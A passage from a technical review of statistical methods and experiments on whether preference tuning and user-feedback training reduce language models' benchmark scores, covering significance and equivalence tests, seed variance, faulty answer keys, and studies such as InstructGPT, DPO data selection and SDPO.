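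These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The original SimpleQA has a milder form of the same problem because it contains near-duplicate questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula for confidence intervals is unreliable for small question sets because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With 20 questions, an interval could extend beyond 100%, or shrink to zero width if the model got everything right. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids both problems.

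The standard formula and Wilson's give modestly different ranges on a test the size of GPQA Diamond. For a model that misses seven of the 198 questions, the standard formula gives 93.9% to 99.0% and Wilson's gives 92.9% to 98.3%. The difference matters more when researchers split a benchmark into subjects with a few dozen questions each. For a paired comparison on a small set, the tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using z.

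### "No significant change" and "no change"

Suppose a model's TruthfulQA score falls from 37% to 34% and the researchers have only the two totals. The z-score is about 1.3, so they report no significant change. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a gain of 1.6, so the result is compatible both with no loss and with a loss that most developers would consider serious. A smaller question set would make a finding of "no significant change" even more likely, so the phrase means little on its own.

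Researchers can support the stronger claim with an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against a fall as large as the margin and one against an equally large rise. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

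In the 12,000-question example, that interval runs from a fall of 0.12 points to a fall of 1.08. With a margin of two points, the models are equivalent. With a margin of one point, the researchers cannot call them equivalent, because 1.08 is just outside it. The fall is therefore both significantly different from zero and demonstrably smaller than two points. Similarly, *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports significant gaps of at most 4.8 points between the languages for four of twelve models, but all twelve passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points.

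Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can always pick one just wide enough to contain what they found. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data, so it sensibly presents them only as limits on how large an effect could be and does not claim equivalence.

If the true change is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

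> n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

where d is the share of answers that change and m is the margin, both as fractions. Singh's version has 0.842 in place of 1.282. That gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but both have to pass, and they do so together only 60% of the time. The correction raises all his requirements by 39%.

If 10% of answers change, a margin of two points requires about 2,100 questions and a margin of one point requires about 8,600. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are large enough for either margin. The smallest margin possible is 3.2 points with TruthfulQA and 6.6 points with GPQA Diamond. These question counts and minimum margins all increase if the true change is not quite zero.

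Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number at all, only words such as "negligible". None released the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to test the claim. Many of the claims may well be true, but the published evidence didn't establish them. In about 70% of the comparisons in Singh's larger collection, the two models' scores were neither significantly different nor demonstrably within two points of each other.

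### Training runs and prompts

The errors discussed so far concern two particular models. A developer deciding whether to release one of them may not need to consider any others. A researcher who claims that a tuning method lowers factual scores also has to consider that running the same method again would produce a different model. The random seed sets details such as the order of the training examples, and its effect on scores varies widely between experiments.

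Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any of the data or training recipe effects they had been trying to interpret. They estimated that, with this much variation, confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs of each version.

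Other experiments found far less variation. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), MMLU scores had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.35 points over three runs. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which coding agents try to improve small language models, reports variation of mostly one to three points, with 6.9 in the worst case. These figures are all rough, because three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely.

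Even seed variation at the low end, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, would lower the z-score in the 12,000-question example from 2.04 to about 1.55. This calculation counts some of the noise twice, because the 1,248 changed answers already include part of the seed's effect. Still, a barely significant result from a single training run is weak evidence about a method.

Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved benchmark accuracy by tens of points. Much of this variation may come from how the answers are scored. In tests of seven models with twelve prompt templates, *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that scores varied much less when a language model judged the answers than when a program looked for an exact match. Giving the original and tuned models the same prompt is necessary but doesn't fully solve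 the problem, because tuning may change which prompts suit a model best.

### Wrong answer keys and memorised questions

Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as an unclear question, several correct options or a wrong answer key. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. One answer marked as correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. MMLU-Pro also has wrong answer keys, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had copied some of them.

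Gema and colleagues stress that removing the faulty questions changes how models rank. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from sixteenth place to joint first. But only 43 virology questions were left, so its lead of 93% to 91% over the models in fifth place is a single question. A more recent audit suggests that faulty answer keys do less harm to comparisons. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI auditor to flag 125 questions in a medical set. Removing them raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged.

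Faulty answer keys should affect a comparison before and after tuning even less, because the same keys apply to both models. They mostly add noise when a model's answers to the faulty questions change. The exception is a model that has memorised the keys. Some models did as well or better on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as a possible sign of memorisation. If tuning causes a model to replace a memorised wrong answer with the right one, its score falls even though it has become more accurate.

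Memorisation can also affect scores on questions with correct answer keys. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet and end up in pre-training text. A lower score after tuning may then reflect the loss of memorised answers, with no change in how well the model answers new questions on the subject. Tuning on user feedback could also raise a benchmark score by accident, if people paste exam questions into a chatbot and react to the answers, and the developer trains on those conversations.

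### Several benchmarks at once

The more benchmarks researchers test, the more likely they are to find a significant change by chance. With ten independent benchmarks and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Holm's method reduces this risk by requiring the smallest probability to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies it to 40 paired tests. The fall in the 12,000-question example, which had a probability of about 4%, would not be significant under this method even with only ten tests.

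Averaging the benchmarks causes the opposite trouble. A loss of three points on TruthfulQA alone lowers a ten-benchmark average by 0.3. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways of combining results:

- The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains as if they came from one large benchmark. It works best when tuning lowers every score a little.
- The maximum-drop test takes the benchmark with the most convincing fall and compares it with the worst fall that luck would produce among that many benchmarks. It works best when the harm is confined to one of them.
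- Fisher's method combines the separate probabilities and is a compromise between the other two.

For preference tuning, the maximum-drop test seems the most useful complement to the pooled test. MMLU-Pro supplied nearly half of the questions in the experiments, so a loss on a small truthfulness benchmark would barely affect the pooled result.

### Score changes without a change in knowledge

A statistically significant fall in score is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the model has lost any facts. The score also depends on whether the model attempts the question and whether the scoring program can find its answer, and preference tuning can change both.

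The choice of scoring program can shift a score by far more than the changes at issue. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used three programs to score the same saved answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The score was 90.4% when the program took the last number in the text, 87.9% when it looked for a number after a set marker, and 54.6% when it searched for loose phrases. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that the scores of five reasoning models also depended on how answers were extracted.

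Scoring both models with the same program doesn't remove the problem if tuning changes how the model ends its answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program found no answer in 16.1% of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses on MMLU-Pro, but in only 1.3% of the largest Gemma 3 model's. Suppose tuning makes answers more conversational, and the share without a readable answer rises from 2% to 3%. The MMLU-Pro script picks at random when it can't read an answer, so it would be right about 10% of the time on those questions instead of 62%. The score would fall by about half a point even if the model's factual knowledge hadn't changed.

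A change in how often a model guesses can also move its score without changing the facts it has learned. Suppose a model reliably answers 400 of 1,000 free-answer questions correctly and guesses the rest, getting one guess in ten right. It scores 46%. If tuning makes it say "I don't know" to half of the questions it would have guessed, it scores 43%. It has lost 30 correct answers and gained none, so the paired z is about 5.5, which is very strong evidence of a change. But it still answers the original 400 questions correctly, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 46% to 61%. On TruthfulQA, the same change would raise the share of answers scored as true, because declining to answer counts as true.

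If a model starts refusing 4% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice set, and it would have guessed on all of them, its score drops by one point. If it refuses questions it can answer, perhaps because a virology question sounds dangerous, its score drops by up to four points.

The length of a model's response matters mainly when the tester limits how much the model may write. A model that learns to give longer explanations will reach the limit more often before stating its answer. Longer reasoning can also help a model get difficult questions right, so the score may rise, fall or stay the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one of their tuned models reasoned in about 150 words and the original in about 1,000, but both had an accuracy of 72.9%.

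Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments also show how to look for such effects. One tuned model scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for the original, but it left out the requested final line in 18% of its answers. Among answers that included the line, the tuned model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. That comparison may overstate the tuned model's accuracy, since it may have left out the line mostly on questions it found hard. Asking the questions again in a stricter format is a better check. On commonsense questions, all twelve tuned models seemed to score lower than before, by 3.0 points. When the researchers put the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

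## Experiments with annotated preferences

Since 2022, researchers have tested models before and after preference tuning, mostly using preferences from hired raters or AI judges. This work produced the early reports of an "alignment tax", a loss of ability after tuning, but the largest losses were in reading, mathematics and following instructions. Scores on factual questions have usually changed by less than a point.

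### InstructGPT and the first alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) to tune the language model to score well on it.

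The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on four public tests. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about a supplied passage, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene, and the fourth test is translation from French to English. None of them mainly tests facts recalled from memory, so these losses, the original "alignment tax", are weak evidence that preference tuning removes knowledge. In the 175-billion-parameter model, most of the loss on DROP had also appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began.

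To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary pre-training text, using the extra term described earlier. The losses shrank on all four tests, and HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward without fully restoring the SQuAD and DROP scores. This makes sense if the penalty only limits drift on the training prompts.

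On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT's answers were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's, although the smallest model trained with the extra term did slightly worse than GPT-3. When instructed to decline if unsure, the tuned models were more likely than GPT-3 to decline instead of stating a falsehood.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether InstructGPT had overfit to its raters' preferences. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new raters with 69.6%. But the new raters came from the same hiring companies, so the result may not hold for the public.

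### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pre-trained model with the released one on multiple-choice questions from professional and school exams. The average score was 73.7% before human-feedback training and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. Scores on individual exams moved by several points in both directions, but many exams are short, and one question on a 60-question paper is worth 1.7 points.

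The training did make GPT-4 less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the questions where it gives its answer an 80% probability. On a subset of MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before the training and 7.4 after.

A model can lose calibration without getting any more questions wrong. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, and the reward in tuning is 0.1 higher for its top answer, with β at 0.1. Under the formula for ideal tuning, the probability of the top answer rises to 80%. The model still chooses the same letter, so its MMLU score stays the same, but it is now more confident on this question and on similar ones where its top answer is wrong. Its score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that uses probabilities would change.

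*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that after PPO, a Llama 3 8B model that answered directly improved from 87.3% to 91.1% accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 9.3 to 6.8 points. A Mistral 7B model barely changed on either measure.

Chat training may also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and finds that the chat version's answers depend more on phrasing. A score from a single prompt is therefore a less reliable measure of what the tuned model knows. As with GPT-4, the comparison covers all the training between the two versions, not just preference tuning.

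### Fourteen sets of preferences

A cleaner test starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to tune one such model, Tülu 2 13B, separately on 14 preference datasets. Their "factuality" score is MMLU. Their TruthfulQA score is the share of free-form answers that two trained classifiers judged both truthful and informative, so declining to answer doesn't raise it. The table shows selected results, in percent.

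| Preference data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | 55.4 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF, hired raters | 54.7 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023, public votes | 55.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024, public votes | 55.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 ratings | 55.3 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |

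MMLU scores fell by an average of 0.05 points across all 14 datasets. The largest change was a fall of 0.7 points with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. If 10% of the answers changed, that fall has a z-score of about 2.6, which would be significant on its own but not after Holm's correction for 14 comparisons. Earlier supervised fine-tuning had changed the score much more, raising it from 52.0% to 55.4%.

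The 12.7-point gain on TruthfulQA is too large to be luck, even for a set of 817 questions. Ivison and colleagues removed TruthfulQA prompts from UltraFeedback before using it, so the model was not trained on the test questions. Since the MMLU score stayed level, the tuned model had probably learned to avoid repeating misconceptions without learning many new facts. The amount of data also mattered. With 500,000 comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the TruthfulQA score rose to 67.4%, but with about 61,000 it was 56.2%, slightly below where it started.

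The Chatbot Arena results are the most relevant to user feedback because visitors to that site write their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Training on their votes left the MMLU score unchanged and improved instruction following, but the safety score fell by 24.5 points with the 2023 votes and 33.7 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers.

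They then compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, using the same preferences for both. PPO scores fresh answers from the model throughout training, which should reduce forgetting. On average, PPO did better in coding, safety and reasoning, but scored 0.1 points lower than DPO on MMLU. Neither method lowered MMLU scores much, so PPO had little forgetting to prevent.

Training on better answers didn't noticeably raise scores on factual questions either. Ivison and colleagues built three subsets of UltraFeedback with answers from strong, middling and weak models. Training on them gave MMLU scores of 55.3%, 55.2% and 55.2%.

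Longer training affected scores on other tests more than scores on MMLU. MMLU scores stayed roughly flat over three passes through the prompts with PPO. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, peaked after one pass. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, peaked after half a pass. The model's win rate with an AI judge rose throughout, so developers who watch only the win rate could train for too long.

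### A moving reference model

In ordinary DPO the reference model stays frozen. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "trust-region" approach that updates it during training, either by blending in some of the current model's weights at every step or by replacing it with the current model at intervals. This lets the model being trained move further from its starting point. The approach raised win rates with a GPT-4 judge, and the paper also reports tests of whether it affected knowledge.

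The experiments used two versions of Llama 3 8B. One had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and was then tuned on the answers already in UltraFeedback. The other was Meta's Instruct model, which wrote eight answers to each prompt and was then tuned on the best and worst of them, as picked by a small ranking model. The table shows the scores before and after ordinary DPO, in percent.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
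|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned base model | 66.7 | 34.6 | 71.3 |
| The same model after DPO | 69.6 | 34.1 | 74.2 |
| Instruct model | 74.6 | 44.9 | 75.2 |
| The same model after DPO | 74.4 | 39.5 | 77.7 |

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' figures, DPO raised the first model's score on MMLU by 2.9 points and lowered its score on MMLU-Pro. They write, however, that DPO slightly lowered both.

The Instruct model's MMLU-Pro score fell 5.4 points. This score comes from MixEval, which uses samples of many benchmarks, and the MMLU-Pro percentages fit a sample of only 185 questions, which would mean the model went from 83 right answers to 73. If 20% of its answers switched between right and wrong, z is about 1.6, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. All nine tuned versions of this model scored 3.3 to 6.5 points lower than the original, so a fluke of one training run is less likely. But they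 all answered the same few questions, so a repeat on the full set of 12,000 would be much more informative. The GPQA sample seems to have had just four questions, since its scores move in steps of 25 points.

TriviaQA scores improved in both models. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this is because tuned models follow instructions better. That is plausible, since a short, direct answer is easier to mark as correct, but they did not test it by rescoring the answers in a way that ignores format. Updating the reference model raised MMLU scores by a further 0.3 to 1.1 points over ordinary DPO, probably too small a difference to detect with only a sample of the benchmark's questions.

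### Which preference pairs cause forgetting

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ask whether some preference pairs do more damage than others. Their method, BALIGN, gives every pair a risk score and trains only on the pairs with the lowest scores. They measure the results in two ways:

> F (forgetting) = average benchmark score before tuning − average after
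>
> R (alignment gain) = preference accuracy after tuning − preference accuracy before

The average in F weights five benchmarks equally: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval (programming problems). Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs where the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. R therefore measures whether the model ranks existing answers as the raters did, not whether people like what it writes. R also depends on answer length, because longer answers usually have a lower total probability.

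The risk score combines three features of a pair. The first is the **reference margin**, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, both under the reference model. Kim and colleagues argue that a large positive margin means the model already favours the right answer and has little to learn, while a large negative one means that training has to reverse a strong preference for the wrong answer. For Llama, they penalise positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones. The support for this feature is mainly experimental, because the DPO loss alone doesn't explain why the margin should matter. The tuned and reference models are identical at the start of training, so every pair has the same weight whatever its margin.

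The second feature is the length difference between the two answers, in tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer gains 3 nats and the rejected one gains 1. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

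The third feature is **vocabulary overlap** with general tasks. Kim and colleagues measure how similar the words in each pair are to those in examples from the general benchmarks, making words that are rare elsewhere count more. They expected pairs with a lot of overlap to interfere with the model weights that general tasks use.

To test each feature separately, they sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by risk, divided them into five equal groups, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each. F and R are in percentage points.

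| Bucket | F: margin | F: length | F: overlap | R: margin | R: length | R: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 3.46 | 2.95 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.61 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 3.12 | 1.67 |

The 20% of the data with the most extreme margins caused by far the most forgetting, and the model learned the least about the raters' preferences from it. Pairs with large length differences also tended to cause more forgetting, but less consistently. Contrary to the theory, vocabulary overlap had no clear relation to forgetting, though more overlap did predict a smaller alignment gain.

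Small differences in F are unreliable because HumanEval has only 164 problems and counts for a fifth of the average. If the paired standard error on each benchmark is about that of a single score, the standard error of F is roughly 0.9 points, mostly from HumanEval. Only the highest-margin bucket clearly differs from the others. Kim and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and always taking the most probable token removed the randomness in the models' answers but not in their training.

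For the main experiment, they tuned Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, which have about 43,000 pairs each. They compared training on all the pairs with training on a random 5% and on the 5% that BALIGN rated safest. The table shows the change from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Model and data | MMLU: all pairs | MMLU: random 5% | MMLU: BALIGN 5% | Average: all pairs | Average: random 5% | Average: BALIGN 5% |
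|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | −2.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −5.4 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama, harmlessness | −3.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The average exaggerates the loss of knowledge. Training Llama on all the helpfulness pairs lowered its score by 9.9 points on IFEval and 8.6 on GSM8K. Together, these two drops account for more than two thirds of the fall in the average. But Llama's losses of 2.6 and 3.1 points on MMLU are significant by every test described earlier, with a z above 4 even without pairing. It also lost 2.1 and 3.8 points on ARC-Challenge's science questions. Qwen's half-point losses on MMLU may be due to chance, since their z is about 1.8 if 10% of its answers changed.

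BALIGN kept the five-benchmark average closest to the starting model in all four cases, and its alignment gain was 1.5 to 4.9 points larger than that of the random 5% each time. But the evidence doesn't show that it protects factual knowledge better than picking pairs at random. On MMLU, it scored about a quarter of a point higher than the random sample with Llama and slightly lower with Qwen, and none of these differences is large enough to be convincing.

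Training on fewer pairs probably explains most of the improvement on MMLU. Three passes over all the helpfulness pairs take about 1,000 weight updates, compared with about 50 for 5% of the pairs. However, training on a small dataset can still lower the score. Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs that are easiest for a model to learn, lowered Llama's MMLU score by 3.9 points on the harmlessness data, more than training on all the pairs did. Easy pairs may often be ones the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which would fit the bucket experiment.

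### The size of the tax on factual questions

With moderate training, preference tuning now seems to lower scores on multiple-choice factual questions by less than a point, if at all. The UltraFeedback result from Ivison and colleagues is good evidence for this. MMLU fell by 0.1 points, and if 10% of the answers changed, the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.3, so the result passes an equivalence test with a one-point margin.

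More aggressive training can lower scores by two or three points. Ivison and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both trained on HH-RLHF with DPO for three passes. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points in Ivison and colleagues' study and by up to 3.1 in Kim and colleagues', although the first study used more than three times as many pairs. A likely reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update and was ten times higher in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The starting model also matters, since Qwen's score fell far less than Llama's at the same learning rate. No experiment here varied the learning rate alone, so its share of the difference is uncertain.

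A developer who wants to protect factual scores therefore has good reason to try a low learning rate and fewer updates first, and to drop pairs with extreme reference margins. Raising β can also help. Kim and colleagues found that higher values generally preserved more of the average score across all five benchmarks but lost some of the alignment gain.

There is much less evidence on free-answer questions. Ivison et al., Gorbatovski et al. and Kim et al. all measured knowledge mainly with MMLU, where the model only has to choose a letter, and none used SimpleQA. The TriviaQA gains suggest that preference tuning can help a model state facts it already has, but a model could have made the same gains by learning to guess more often.

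## Experiments with logged user conversations

Logged conversations are closer to user feedback than annotated preferences are, but they can't replace a live test, because the answers in the public logs mostly come from older models and the original users never see the tuned one. When researchers trained models on users' reactions in these logs, MMLU-Pro scores stayed level or rose slightly, whereas training a model to copy the logged answers lowered its score by about seven points.

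### From a user's next message to a training signal

Kleine Buening and colleagues train models with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). A model often writes a better answer after reading the user's complaint about its first one, and SDPO trains it to write more like the better answer on its first try. The method uses neither a reward model nor pairs of answers.

The method needs the conversation so far, the answer in the log and the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. Training then takes four steps:

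1. The model reads the conversation up to the question and computes how likely it would be to write each token of the logged answer, given the tokens before it.
2. It reads the same conversation again, this time with the complaint added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer, and recomputes the probability of the same tokens.
3. Each token receives a score, the difference between the two log-probabilities:

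> score = log p(token | conversation, next message) − log p(token | conversation)

4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

In a made-up example, the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 50% to 55%, a score of +0.10, and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 60% to 6%, a score of −2.30. Training would barely affect the answer but strongly discourage the extra words. A thumbs down would count against the whole reply.

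Users often change the subject, and the method works fairly well when they do. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then for 27 × 4, and every word of the email scores close to zero. If the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative scores. These examples were selected, but they show why unrelated messages should add little noise.

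A factual correction works only if the model accepts it. If a user points out that Australia's capital is Canberra and the model agrees on a second reading, "Sydney" gets a negative score. But if a user wrongly insists on Sydney and the model agrees, the same calculation gives "Canberra" a negative score. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles to the prompt used in the second reading.

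They also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward. The argument assumes that users choose their next message partly by how rewarding it makes the exchange, and that the model updates on that message exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The average score of a whole answer y is then

> r(y) − log Z(y)

where r(y) is the hidden reward. Unlike the Z in DPO, this one varies with the answer, so it does not cancel and a higher score need not mean a higher reward. For example, an answer worth 10 to the user whatever they write next would score zero, and so would an answer worth nothing. What the formula measures is how strongly the answer affects the user's next message. That is useful for detecting complaints, but it isn't the same as satisfaction.

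### Four models trained on WildFeedback

The main experiment uses WildFeedback, a set of about 3% of the conversations in WildChat, chosen by looking for signs of dissatisfaction, corrections and requests for revision. Of its roughly 20,000 conversations, 6,000 end after one answer and so contain no user reaction. The other 14,000 contain about 50,000 answers followed by a user message.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and two versions of Olmo3-7B, from before and after its own DPO stage. They tried four learning rates on Qwen3-4B and used the one they chose for all four models. In the table, AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate against a fixed set of answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The last two columns show the paired formula's results for MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, assuming that 10% or 20% of answers switched between right and wrong.

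| Model | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro | Change | z at 10% | z at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 58.1 → 58.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 62.5 → 63.3 | +0.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Olmo3-7B before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 23.7 → 24.0 | +0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 28.4 → 28.7 | +0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The paper marks every change of more than 0.1 points with an arrow, so three of the four MMLU-Pro results appear as improvements. But 0.1 points is a net change of 12 questions, which is far too small to detect with this benchmark. The two Olmo gains could easily be due to chance.

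The Qwen3-8B gain is statistically significant if tuning changed fewer than about 20% of the answers, or fewer than about 12% after Holm's correction for four models. The paper doesn't report this share, but in MMLU-Pro tests by Kübler and colleagues, even compressing a model changed more than 15% of its answers. There was also only one training run per model, so the gain is suggestive at best.

The evidence that scores did not fall is stronger. Even if 20% of the answers changed, the 90% confidence interval for every model excludes a fall of one point. The largest fall within any of the intervals is 0.77 points, for Qwen3-4B. That model and both Olmo versions also pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin, though the Olmo versions pass only narrowly. The intervals account for the choice of questions, but not for how much the result of a single training run could vary by chance.

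Qwen3-4B is the best case here because a steady score is more informative when tuning has clearly changed the model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, rose by 8.2 points, while its score on MMLU-Pro's exam questions hardly moved. However, it lost 1.2 points on the maths and coding prompts in Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge.

The earlier Olmo version barely changed on any test, so its steady MMLU-Pro score is weak evidence of what heavier tuning would do. Both Olmo scores are also surprisingly low, well below the score of the older Llama-3-8B base model. Perhaps the scoring script failed to find many of Olmo's answers, in which case a gain of 0.3 points could come from responses that end more clearly.

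Kleine Buening and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA. They used the multiple-choice version in which the model must give the one true option the highest probability. The score went from 36.6% before tuning to 36.47% after, or from 299 right answers to 298. They describe this as no change in performance, but if 10% of the answers switched, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.7, so a modest loss of truthfulness could have gone unnoticed. Scores on two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, also changed by no more than a quarter of a point.

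A repeat of the Qwen3-8B experiment used 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The MMLU-Pro score went from 62.5% to 62.4%, so leaving out the selection step did no visible harm. The model trained on WildFeedback scored 0.9 points higher than this one, with a z of 2.2 if 20% of their answers differed. Complaints and corrections may therefore have taught the model something that helps in exams, such as checking its work, but one run on each dataset is too few to be sure.

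### Copying the logged answers

To test whether SDPO was only imitating ChatGPT indirectly, Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the answers in WildFeedback with supervised fine-tuning. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, its AlpacaEval win rate halved to 18.9%, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 8.7 points. These results are from the best of four learning rates. The drop in MMLU-Pro has a z-score above 10 even in an unpaired test, so sampling error can't explain it.

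The result rules out imitation as the source of SDPO's gains. It is less useful as a measure of forgetting, because imitation tends to cause forgetting even with good text, and the text here was also poor. Some of it came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

A model that has learned to copy an older chatbot may reason less before it answers an MMLU-Pro question, so part of the fall in its score may not reflect lost knowledge. Testing the same model on the original MMLU, where it writes no reasoning, would help to separate this effect from lost knowledge.

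Training the model on the reactions in the 14,000 conversations did not change its exam scores, but training it on the replies in the same conversations lowered them sharply. For a developer, this difference matters more than its exact cause.

### A reward model built from user reactions

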